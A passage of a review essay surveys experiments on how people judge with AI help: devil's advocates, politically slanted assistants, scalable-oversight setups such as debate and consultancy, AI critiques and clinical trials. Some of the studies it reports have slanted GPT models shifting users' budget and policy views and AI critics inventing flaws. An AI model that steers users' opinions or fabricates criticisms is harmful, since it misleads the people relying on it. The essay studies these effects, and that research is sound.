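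One group worked without AI. Other groups saw an AI's estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. The last group had two buttons, one that revealed the evidence for and one that revealed the evidence against. This design was closest to Miller's proposal because people chose what to look at and when. It had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 without AI and 0.173 with the AI's estimate alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People with the buttons spent about ten seconds longer on each estimate than people without AI.

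Kornowicz attributes the result partly to superficial use of the evidence. Yet most people with buttons (57 of 91) opened both sides for all four individuals. They usually opened the two sides within seconds of each other, which suggests that they were not using the evidence to test a view of their own. When people described how they had decided, those with any form of AI mentioned on average between 1.6 and 2.0 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for those without AI. The people with AI may have left some of the thinking to it, or they may have mentioned fewer facts because they also had the AI to talk about.

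Hypothesis-driven support could do little to help on this task. Income is either above the median or not, so evidence against one answer is evidence for the other. Listing arguments on both sides therefore adds nothing to an ordinary, balanced explanation. When there are three possible house price categories, evidence against "high" does not settle whether the price is "low" or "medium".

The AI in this experiment was also right in 15 of the 20 cases the researcher drew on, which is close to the accuracy at which, by the rough calculation above, the advantage in the house-price experiment would have disappeared. This experiment showed no sign of a benefit, but with only four estimates per person it would probably have missed a gain as small as the one Le and colleagues found, so it does not refute their result. Because it included a group without AI, which theirs lacked, it is better evidence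 on whether such a tool is worth having at all.

### Discrimination and the evidence threshold

People can be equally accurate with two designs but make different mistakes. Researchers detect this with signal detection theory, which measures discrimination and threshold separately. Discrimination (*d*′) is how well someone tells true cases from false ones, and the threshold (*c*) is how much evidence they need before saying "yes". Both are calculated from the hit rate (*H*), which is the share of true cases to which the person says "yes", and the false-alarm rate (*F*), which is the same share for false cases.

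*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, a rate of 0.80 becomes 0.84 and a rate of 0.20 becomes −0.84.

Suppose one auditor flags 80 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 20 percent of the honest ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. A second auditor flags 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 34 percent of the honest ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.69 and a *c* of −0.43. The two are about equally good at telling fraudulent accounts from honest ones, but the second needs less evidence to flag an account.

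If half of 100 accounts are fraudulent, the first auditor misses ten frauds and accuses ten honest clients. The second misses five and accuses seventeen. Their accuracy is almost the same, at 80 and 78 percent. The difference in their errors matters more when fraud is rare. Among 1,000 accounts, ten of them fraudulent, the second auditor catches one more fraud than the first, on average, and accuses about 139 more honest clients.

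In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare five designs. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The sets came from a puzzle that includes deliberately misleading words. Some people had no help, and the rest saw output that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4 and adjusted to be right 70 percent of the time.

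Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, and neither did discrimination. The threshold did:

| Design | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The threshold fell about as much among people who could explore other interpretations as among those who saw only the recommendation. The fall was larger among people who received an explanation. Similarly, at MIT Solve, evaluators followed some of GPT-4's rejections more often when it gave reasons.

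Benk and Miller conclude that hypothesis-driven support leaves people's standards of evidence unchanged, but the evidence for this is uneven. Support without a recommendation clearly lowered the evidence threshold less than a recommendation with an explanation did. But it differed from a plain recommendation by only 0.10, less than twice the standard error of each estimate (0.06), so these two designs may not differ in their effect on the threshold.

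It is also unclear whether the lower thresholds did harm. People without AI had a threshold of 1.16, which is very cautious. At that threshold, someone with a *d*′ of 1 would spot 25 percent of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5 percent of those that were absent. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37 and 9 percent. That person would then make fewer mistakes overall if half of the puzzles contained the theme, but Benk and Miller do not report the actual share. They have forensic work in mind, where a high threshold makes sense because a false "yes" can put an innocent person under suspicion. A doctor screening for a treatable cancer might prefer the lower one.

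People who knew more about such puzzles discriminated better but had similar thresholds, from which Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That doesn't follow, because the two groups could have the same average threshold even if a recommendation shifted one group's threshold much more than the other's. The right test would compare the size of the shift in each group.

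### What twenty trials can establish

Each person in this experiment judged only 20 puzzles, ten for practice with feedback and ten without. If five of ten puzzles contain the theme, a person's hit rate can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. One more correct answer that raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 changes *c* by 0.29, which is more than the average effect of a plain recommendation. Someone who spots all five has a hit rate of 1, for which Z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the hit rate before calculating *c*.

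Twenty trials therefore give little information about any one person's threshold. They can establish an average shift between groups, because the noise largely cancels out over the roughly 58 people in each, but they are less useful for showing that two groups are the same. Judging by the precision of the threshold estimates, the experiment could easily have missed a rise of 0.2 in *d*′, which would take someone from 80 percent correct on each kind of puzzle to about 83 percent. That improvement would matter to a hospital or a tax office.

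Twenty trials are also too few to show whether the effect lasts. People who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds between the practice round and the test, while people with no AI or with hypothesis-driven support did not. Their thresholds might keep falling with further use, or they might have adjusted once to a tool they had just learned was usually right. Over the same period, discrimination improved in every group, and most among people with hypothesis-driven support. If that continued, the design might help people who use it every day. For now, the extra time it takes is clearer than its benefit, since people averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle with it and 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

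Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, count only a handful of tools of this kind, one of which uses language models to write the evidence on each side. They propose replacing the weight of evidence with a network of arguments that support or attack each other. In their example, a cough and a high fever affect the diagnosis, which in turn affects the treatment. A doctor who disagrees with any link can change its strength and see how the results change. That would address one weakness of adding up separate facts, but the system also ranks the hypotheses. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preference, not a decision. A hurried user is still likely to see the top item as a recommendation, and in Benk and Miller's experiment the chance to explore alternatives did not cancel the effect of a recommendation.

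### Devil's advocates

Hypothesis-driven support works only if people choose to look at the case against the hypothesis they favour. A devil's advocate, who argues against a view regardless of their own opinion, presents that case to them. This resembles asking people to consider the opposite, except that someone else supplies the counterarguments.

Disagreement can make people rely less on an AI without making them more selective about when they rely on it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports an experiment in which people saw other people's judgements alongside an AI's advice. They followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, regardless of how often the other people agreed with it. A good devil's advocate has to make people doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones.

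*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 in an experiment with 120 small groups, most of them with three members. For each of eight American defendants, members first predicted on their own whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and voted. In some groups, the devil's advocate joined the chat. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first view, and it either posted three short objections at the start or replied throughout to members who took the side it opposed.

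Of the four versions, only the advocate that argued against the AI and replied throughout improved accuracy significantly compared with discussion alone. The gain was at most about seven percentage points, or half a case in eight. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), and with four comparisons, the probability of at least one such result by chance is nearly one in five.

Chiang and colleagues most wanted to see a gain in decisions about Black defendants with few previous crimes, but the improvement came mainly from decisions about other defendants. They had trained the AI on data that left out the first group, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5 percent of them, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. No version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The version that posted its objections to the AI only at the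 start may have made groups follow correct predictions slightly more often, which might happen if people find the objections weak and conclude that the AI is right. Some groups lost patience with their advocates, whose messages could be repetitive or include questions about facts that were not in the file.

Members of the groups that improved rated their own performance the lowest of all the groups. They also found their teammates' contributions less precise and less useful than members of groups without an advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion unpleasant even if it helped.

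This makes it risky to judge such a tool by how people feel about it. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave twelve groups of four a GPT-4o devil's advocate that argued against the emerging consensus after about every eight messages. Each group had three "senior" members and one "junior" whose pay supposedly depended on the seniors' approval. With the advocate, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and juniors gained the most. The tool was meant to make juniors feel safer about speaking up, but they did not feel significantly safer. The tasks, such as choosing whom to promote, had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether the decisions improved.

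### Assistants that take sides

A politically slanted assistant agrees with some users and challenges others, whereas a devil's advocate argues against whatever position it is given. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* tested versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings in randomized trials with 2,500 people, who used them on tasks that involved evaluating information. It reports that people who used the slanted versions performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than people who used a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's politics opposed the user's. However, users underrated the slanted assistants' contribution and overrated that of the neutral ones.

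The proposed explanation is that a neutral assistant gives people no reason to stop and think. That fits the other experiments in which people accepted a chatbot's answers with little scrutiny.

Other evidence suggests that people shift in the direction of an assistant's bias. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, people divided a city's spare money between four services, discussed their plan with the assistant and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. People who recognised that the assistant was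 biased were still influenced by it.

The two results can both be true. A person who disagrees with an assistant may examine its claims more closely and still end up closer to its opinion. When a task has a right answer, closer examination can show up as better performance. A city budget has no right answer, so Fisher and colleagues could measure only the change in opinion, and moving towards a view after hearing arguments for it is not in itself a mistake. For their other task, they deliberately chose obscure topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900, so people knew little they could use to challenge the assistant's case. Most began by asking it what the topic was. A slanted assistant seems most likely to help people who know enough to argue back and to mislead those who rely on it for the facts.

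### Arguing against the machine or against the person

In the groups that predicted reoffending, an advocate that argued against the AI seemed to work better than one that argued against the majority, although the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.064). Chiang and colleagues suggest that an attack on people's own view threatens their confidence and makes them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the advocate that replied throughout opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI. Chiang and colleagues also note that people tend to find a dissenter who sincerely holds the view more persuasive.

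A simpler explanation may be that the majority was right more often than the AI when the two disagreed. Every prediction in that experiment was a yes or a no, so in those cases the advocate against the AI argued for the majority's answer, and the advocate against the majority argued for the AI's. When the AI and the majority agreed, both advocates argued for the same answer. The comparison therefore partly tests whether it helps more to argue for the majority's answer or the AI's, and the AI was right in only 56 percent of cases on average. An advocate that always opposed an AI with 90 percent accuracy would argue for the wrong answer 90 percent of the time.

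This suggests aiming the objection at whichever is more likely to be wrong, the person or the AI. On tasks where the AI is now clearly better, that would usually be the person, who is also harder to persuade. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) measured how hard people are to persuade. They asked 223 people to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with a search assistant running on GPT-4. The assistant was slanted towards some people's existing opinions, slanted against others', and neutral for the rest.

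With the neutral assistant, 16 percent of people's queries sought support for their own view. An agreeable assistant raised this to 43 percent. An opposing one lowered it only to 12 percent, and that drop could easily be due to chance. The opposing assistant also did not significantly change people's opinions or how far they trusted a new article that contradicted them. It did reduce the share of arguments for their own side in the short essays they wrote afterwards, which was 16 percent, compared with 35 percent after the neutral assistant. People repeated the opposing arguments they had been given but did not look for more. The opposing assistant had less room to affect queries than the agreeable one, because the share seeking support was already low with the neutral assistant. Even so, on this evidence an assistant can strengthen one-sided searching much more easily than it can reduce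 it.

An advocate that always objects would object to a right answer too, so the objection alone should not change how likely the answer seems. Only the content of the argument can justify a change of mind, and the person has to be able to tell a strong argument from a weak one. One way to make that easier is to add a second advocate for the other side. In the trials with 2,500 people, some participants had two assistants, one with politics on each side of their own. This closed the gap between how much the assistants helped and how much participants thought they had helped.

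## Experiments on checking a model's answer with the model's help

Sometimes a person only has to decide whether a model's answer is right. An editor may have to decide whether to approve a model's summary of a court case, or a manager may have to do the same for its analysis of a contract. The checker often has less information about the subject to draw on than the model does. The model itself can then help by arguing for a different answer, criticising its own or suggesting what to look up.

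AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Much of their work compares two arrangements. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and a person judges whether it is right. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Debate's proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

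Researchers usually assign the consultant a side, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy the model picks the side, which is closer to how people use chatbots. This difference affects every comparison below, because someone who believes whatever an assigned consultant argues will be right 50 percent of the time, while someone who believes an open consultant will be right as often as the model is.

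### Whether questioning a model helps people judge it

In an early experiment with encouraging results, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot to consult. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that people had no time to read in full. On both kinds, people with the chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the chatbot and asking it for specific facts had helped.

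Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the transcripts and found little sign of this. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation to test the model's consistency were also less likely to be right.

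A much simpler strategy could explain the success on these questions: people answer when they know and otherwise copy the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model is right 65 percent of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets those 20 right and copies 52 right answers on the other 80. The total of 72 beats the model's 65 without the person judging any of the model's answers. This advantage would disappear with a newer model that also answers those 20 questions correctly.

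The reanalysis removes much of the reason to think that cross-examining a model helps, but it does not show that questioning a model does harm. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and the comparison does not adjust for difficulty. The simple strategy also does not explain the success with the stories, where people had little knowledge of their own to draw on and the number of messages made no difference.

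### Reading arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people would seldom know the answer. They gave 192 online workers four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The workers said how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then gave new probabilities. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. They told the workers that the model was usually but not always right.

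Before the conversation, half of the workers also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This is a version of "considering the opposite" in which the model, rather than the worker, produces the arguments.

| | Conversation only | Arguments for both answers, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
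| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

A shift of 1.60 in log-odds multiplies the odds on the model's answer by about five, and a shift of 1.07 multiplies them by about three. Someone who began at 50 percent would end at 83 percent or 74 percent, respectively. The arguments therefore reduced the model's influence. People who read them were also significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different, and their Brier score was significantly worse.

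These results are consistent because the model was wrong on only one question in four, so a gain of 16 percentage points on its mistakes would raise overall accuracy by just four points. With fewer than 400 answers in each group, a four-point difference can easily arise by chance, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest overall gain from none. The finding about the model's mistakes is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

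The Brier score can get worse while accuracy improves because it rewards confidence in right answers as well as punishing confidence in wrong ones. Imagine someone who gives the model's answer 80 percent on all four questions. This person gets three right and has a Brier score of 0.19. Someone else gives the right answer 55 percent every time. They get all four right, including the one that the model got wrong, but score 0.20 because they were barely sure of any of them. (The published scores are higher than these, probably because Recchia and colleagues added up the errors on both answers, which doubles the score.)

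Recchia and colleagues explain the worse score in a similar way. People who did not see the arguments trusted the model more, and it was usually right. That can't be the whole explanation. People started with about 53 percent confidence in the model's answer, so if everyone had moved by the average amount for their group, they would have ended at 85 percent without the arguments and 77 percent with them. For a model right 75 percent of the time, 77 percent gives the better score. The arguments must also have led some people to doubt right answers much more than their group did on average.

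Overall, people were right 71 percent of the time after talking to the model. They would have done better by copying its first answer. The same was true in most of the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues in which the AI was more accurate than people working alone. After talking to the model, people caught 72 of its 192 mistakes. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and given arguments for it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. This method depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that it will work on more capable models.

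### Researching the answer online

People in that experiment could consult only the model. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, gave them 48 questions over several weeks and let them search the web. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the text into a search engine.

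For each question, people first gave their own probabilities. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave new probabilities. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes on research without AI and gave probabilities a third time. GPT-4's answers were right on 36 of the 48 questions.

Half of them also received a plan for checking the answer. It listed six research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own reasoning, each with a priority. One item asked for the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 had chosen between two verbs, and its research questions began with the exact meaning of each.

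The plan did not help. People who had it were right 73 percent of the time, and people without it 74 percent. Among the 67 people in the first round, those with the plan did slightly but significantly worse, at 72 percent against 74. Among the 39 in a later round, there was no significant difference. For that round, the researchers added a $15 bonus for most right answers and let people stop once they felt more searching was pointless. Either change may have affected the result, but the later round was also too small to detect such a slight disadvantage.

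The plans were mediocre. For the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39 percent of the research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 percent. People with a plan moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without one, and less far towards its right answers.

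More worryingly, after 20 minutes of searching, people in both groups were surer of GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. On average, the search did roughly double the odds that people gave to the right answer. But GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions, so trusting it more on every question would produce some of that improvement.

### Confirmation bias or missing evidence

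Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes some participants' accounts. One participant looked up each research question to see whether the results agreed with GPT-4, which is a positive test strategy. Another found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer and concluded that the answer had to be correct.

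That last inference can be reasonable. Suppose someone is 75 percent sure of a model's answer, and knows that their research would expose 40 percent of wrong answers and would never seem to refute a right one. If they find no objection, they should become 83 percent sure. Even without bias, they will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. The conference paper concedes that evidence against GPT-4 was hard to find, because the research questions were poor, the subjects were specialised and time was short.

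But scarce evidence cannot by itself explain why average confidence in wrong answers rose in the experiment. The person in the example exposes four in ten of the wrong answers and drops their confidence in those to zero. Their confidence in the other six in ten rises to 83 percent, so their average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75 percent to 50. If refutations were impossible to find and the person knew this, failing to find one would leave their confidence at 75 percent.

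The rise may be due to confirmation bias, or to people overrating their own searching. If someone expects to expose 40 percent of wrong answers but exposes only 5 percent, their confidence in a wrong answer will rise from 75 to 79 percent on average. This person has misjudged how thorough the search was, but has not favoured the model's answer when choosing or reading the evidence.

The web may also have misled people. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of online text, so where it was wrong, the easiest pages to find may support the same wrong answer. Everyone had the same 12 questions on which GPT-4 was wrong, so misleading pages on a few topics could have raised the average no matter how many people took part.

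The instructions may also have contributed. In the first round, the researchers told people who had run out of ideas to spend their remaining time verifying claims in GPT-4's answer. Someone who does that will mostly find claims that check out, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. The researchers dropped this instruction for the later round, but confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the instruction was not the only cause.

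Ten other people answered the questions using web searches but no AI. They were right 73 percent of the time, about as often as people who had seen GPT-4's answer. Unaided non-experts could do little better than guess on these questions, so the web must have contained useful evidence on many of them. This makes it less likely that evidence was out of reach, but the overall score doesn't show how the ten did on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They might have scored 73 percent on those too, or only 52 percent on those and 80 percent on the rest. In the second case, evidence against GPT-4's mistakes was scarce.

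The top two of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 got only 36 right, so these two must have got at least seven and six of its 12 wrong answers right. The true numbers are probably higher, because those minimums assume a perfect score on the other 36. Good searchers could apparently find the evidence in many cases.

Of the ten people who had not seen GPT-4's answers, the two worst got only 50 and 58 percent right, less than nearly everyone who had seen them. The two best of all 116 people were also among the ten, and the chance of that would be below one in a hundred if the answers had made no difference. Both results fit the idea that GPT-4's answers pulled everyone towards its own score of 75 percent, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. However, Recchia and colleagues did not assign the ten at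 random, and the group is so small that its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 82 percent.

GPT-4's answers probably kept some people from finding or accepting its mistakes. It is still unclear whether this was confirmation bias, because people who know a model is usually right have good reason to trust it when they are unsure.

A better experiment would randomly give people working on the same question a model's argument for the right answer, an equally good argument for the wrong one, or no argument, and then let everyone search. If the people with no argument also failed to find the right answer, evidence was scarce. If they found it and the people with the wrong argument did not, the argument had kept those people from finding it, and the researchers could check a log of their searches to see whether they had ever looked into the other answer. To test how people weigh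 evidence, the researchers could give everyone the same folder of web pages, including one that refutes the wrong answer, and ask how strong each page is. Confirmation bias would lead people who had read the wrong argument to rate the refutation lower than others did. The participants in the existing experiment recorded their screens, so part of this analysis may already be possible.

### Debate against a single adviser

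Neither experiment tested a full debate, in which the two sides answer each other. Earlier tests of debate had given mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue in such a setting. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, but a stronger consultant made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often, whichever side it was assigned.

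Those judges had few prior opinions about the texts, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had strong ones. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion with either one GPT-4o adviser or two that argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the advisers, which had access to reference documents.

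Debate raised accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61 to 60 percent. Among people who accepted the consensus, final accuracy was much higher with debate (71 percent) than with a single adviser (56 percent). Among sceptics, the difference (69 percent against 64) was not statistically significant.

The researchers had assigned the single adviser's side at random, so it was wrong about half of the time. The results show how people responded in each case:

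| The single adviser | People who were right before | People who were right after |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the person and was right | 100% | 90% |
| Agreed with the person and was wrong | 0% | 19% |
| Disagreed with the person and was right | 0% | 75% |
| Disagreed with the person and was wrong | 100% | 49% |

Overall, people reached the right answer in 84 percent of sessions where the adviser was right and 37 percent of sessions where it was wrong. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which used a different model and different subjects, implies almost the same rates, about 82 and 38 percent.

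These rates allow a rough estimate of how well people would do with a single adviser that chose its own side. If people responded to it in the same way, they would match the 70 percent they reached with debate when the adviser was right about 70 percent of the time, and do better when it was more accurate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method like debate had beaten open consultancy with people as judges and a leading model as consultant. In many of the reported victories for debate, the researchers had forced the competing adviser to be wrong half of the time.

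How often the single source was wrong also explains why the Brier scores from two experiments seem to conflict. People who heard both sides had the better score in the COVID-19 experiment (0.231 against 0.335) but the worse one in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Trusting a single source worsens the score much more when that source is wrong half of the time, as in the COVID-19 experiment, than when it is wrong a quarter of the time, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

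*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a stronger model. It collected 507 judgements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants held a false belief about the topic as a whole. Each participant judged one claim, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that had been assigned a side, and then judged the claim again.

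Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent with debate, a significant gain, and went from 51 to 49 percent with the single adviser. But the people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The final score of 58 percent is also only eight points above what guessing would give.

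Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. When they combined people's answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it, which they describe as one of the largest gains. But the individuals in this analysis were right 61 percent of the time after the debate, so voting added only about two points. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised accuracy to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their answers.

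People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Judgements made with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, though they made up only 28 percent of the total. An organisation could accept these judgements and send the rest to someone else. In the web research experiment, by contrast, people became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

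### True and false criticisms

In a critique, unlike a debate, nobody defends the answer. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, introduced CriticGPT, which looks for mistakes in computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues also wrote that critics in general tend to invent more problems when they report more of the real ones.

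Models often invent problems when they review a claim. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked five models to review claims that contained a known flaw. Every review in a sample of 100 criticised something, but one of the researchers counted 56 that missed the real flaw, and a stricter count by a language model found 61. An expert might easily answer an objection that misses the real flaw, and the claim could then look sounder than it is.

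The COVID-19 experiment suggests how people respond to false criticism, because the adviser sometimes argued against beliefs that were true. Of the people whose correct answer was challenged, 51 percent gave it up, compared with 75 percent of those whose false belief was challenged. People could therefore tell good objections from bad ones to some extent, but not well.

These two rates imply that a critic that always objects does more good than harm only if more than 40 percent of people are wrong to begin with. Among 100 people of whom 40 are wrong, it would correct about 30 and mislead about 30. The same threshold applies to a critic that always attacks a model's answer, provided that people start out believing the model and respond to criticism of its answer as they did to criticism of their own view. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, such a critic would correct seven or eight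 mistakes in 100 answers and turn people against about 46 right ones. The advisers in the experiment argued over three rounds and had instructions to persuade, so a short list of possible problems would probably move people less in both directions.

A critique can also narrow what people look at. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny trial in which four people rated a scientific paper with the help of one detailed AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers, who had worked separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Sharing a critique naturally makes people agree more, and nobody knows which ratings were better. But an editor would be mistaken to treat the agreement as four independent opinions, because all four people relied on the same list of faults.

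### Evidence without a verdict

All of these methods give people arguments. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people do better with the evidence alone. They asked online workers to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of its work to different groups of about 70 people. One group saw a short debate made up of two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

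The main results concern 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. It judged 60 percent of them correctly, while people without help judged 69 percent correctly. Of the nine forms of help, only the search results with selected quotations significantly raised people's accuracy, to 73 percent.

When the fact-checker was right, people who saw only the evidence did better than people without help (79 percent against 71). When it was wrong, they did no worse (64 against 62). People who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent when it was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. The debate made no significant difference in either case. Showing both sides removed the over-reliance that a single report caused, but also the benefit, perhaps because people ignored two reports that contradicted each other.

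This may explain why GPT-4's research plans failed where selected quotations succeeded. A plan lists what to look for, but people still have to do the searching, which was the part they found hard. Quotations save them that work and let them draw their own conclusions. The model's choice of quotations isn't neutral, but people can at least read them and disagree.

When the researchers later repeated the test with workers who had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 percent. The quotations no longer helped these workers, and the complete report, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Help that suits beginners may therefore reduce the accuracy of people who check such answers every day.

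People are harder to help when they do not know the subject. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, from fields such as advanced science, reading comprehension and deception detection. They showed people the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, which was about the same as the model's own. The gain was 17 points on questions the model got right and a non-significant 5 points on those it got wrong.

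In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for two answers helped most when the model was wrong. The results may differ because those participants already had two possible answers, so the arguments could only help them choose. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions had more than two options or none, so the model's two suggestions also gave people an idea of what the answer might be, and its first choice was often right.

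Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work of checking. The model split each question into parts and answered them all, and people then answered the parts where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, 18 on very difficult exam questions and 25 on reading comprehension, although each figure comes from a few dozen questions at most. Accuracy did not rise on three tests of whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had divided up the topic of each conversation, so nobody had to judge whether the speaker was honest.

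## Clinical trials in which doctors received wrong advice

Doctors know their subject, so they should be harder to mislead than online workers checking facts in an unfamiliar field. In the first well-known trial with a language model, the problem was instead that doctors gained little from good advice.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run at the end of 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the whole answer.

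The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, although this figure comes from only three runs with a prompt the researchers had refined. Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure why the doctors scored so far below the model. They may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

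Later results were better. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2025 trial made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4, but took longer. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a much larger gain among 58 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had training in AI. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 percent and those without it 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Training alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had it. The doctors without AI scored far lower than those in the American trial, which left more room for improvement.

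### Advice with inserted errors

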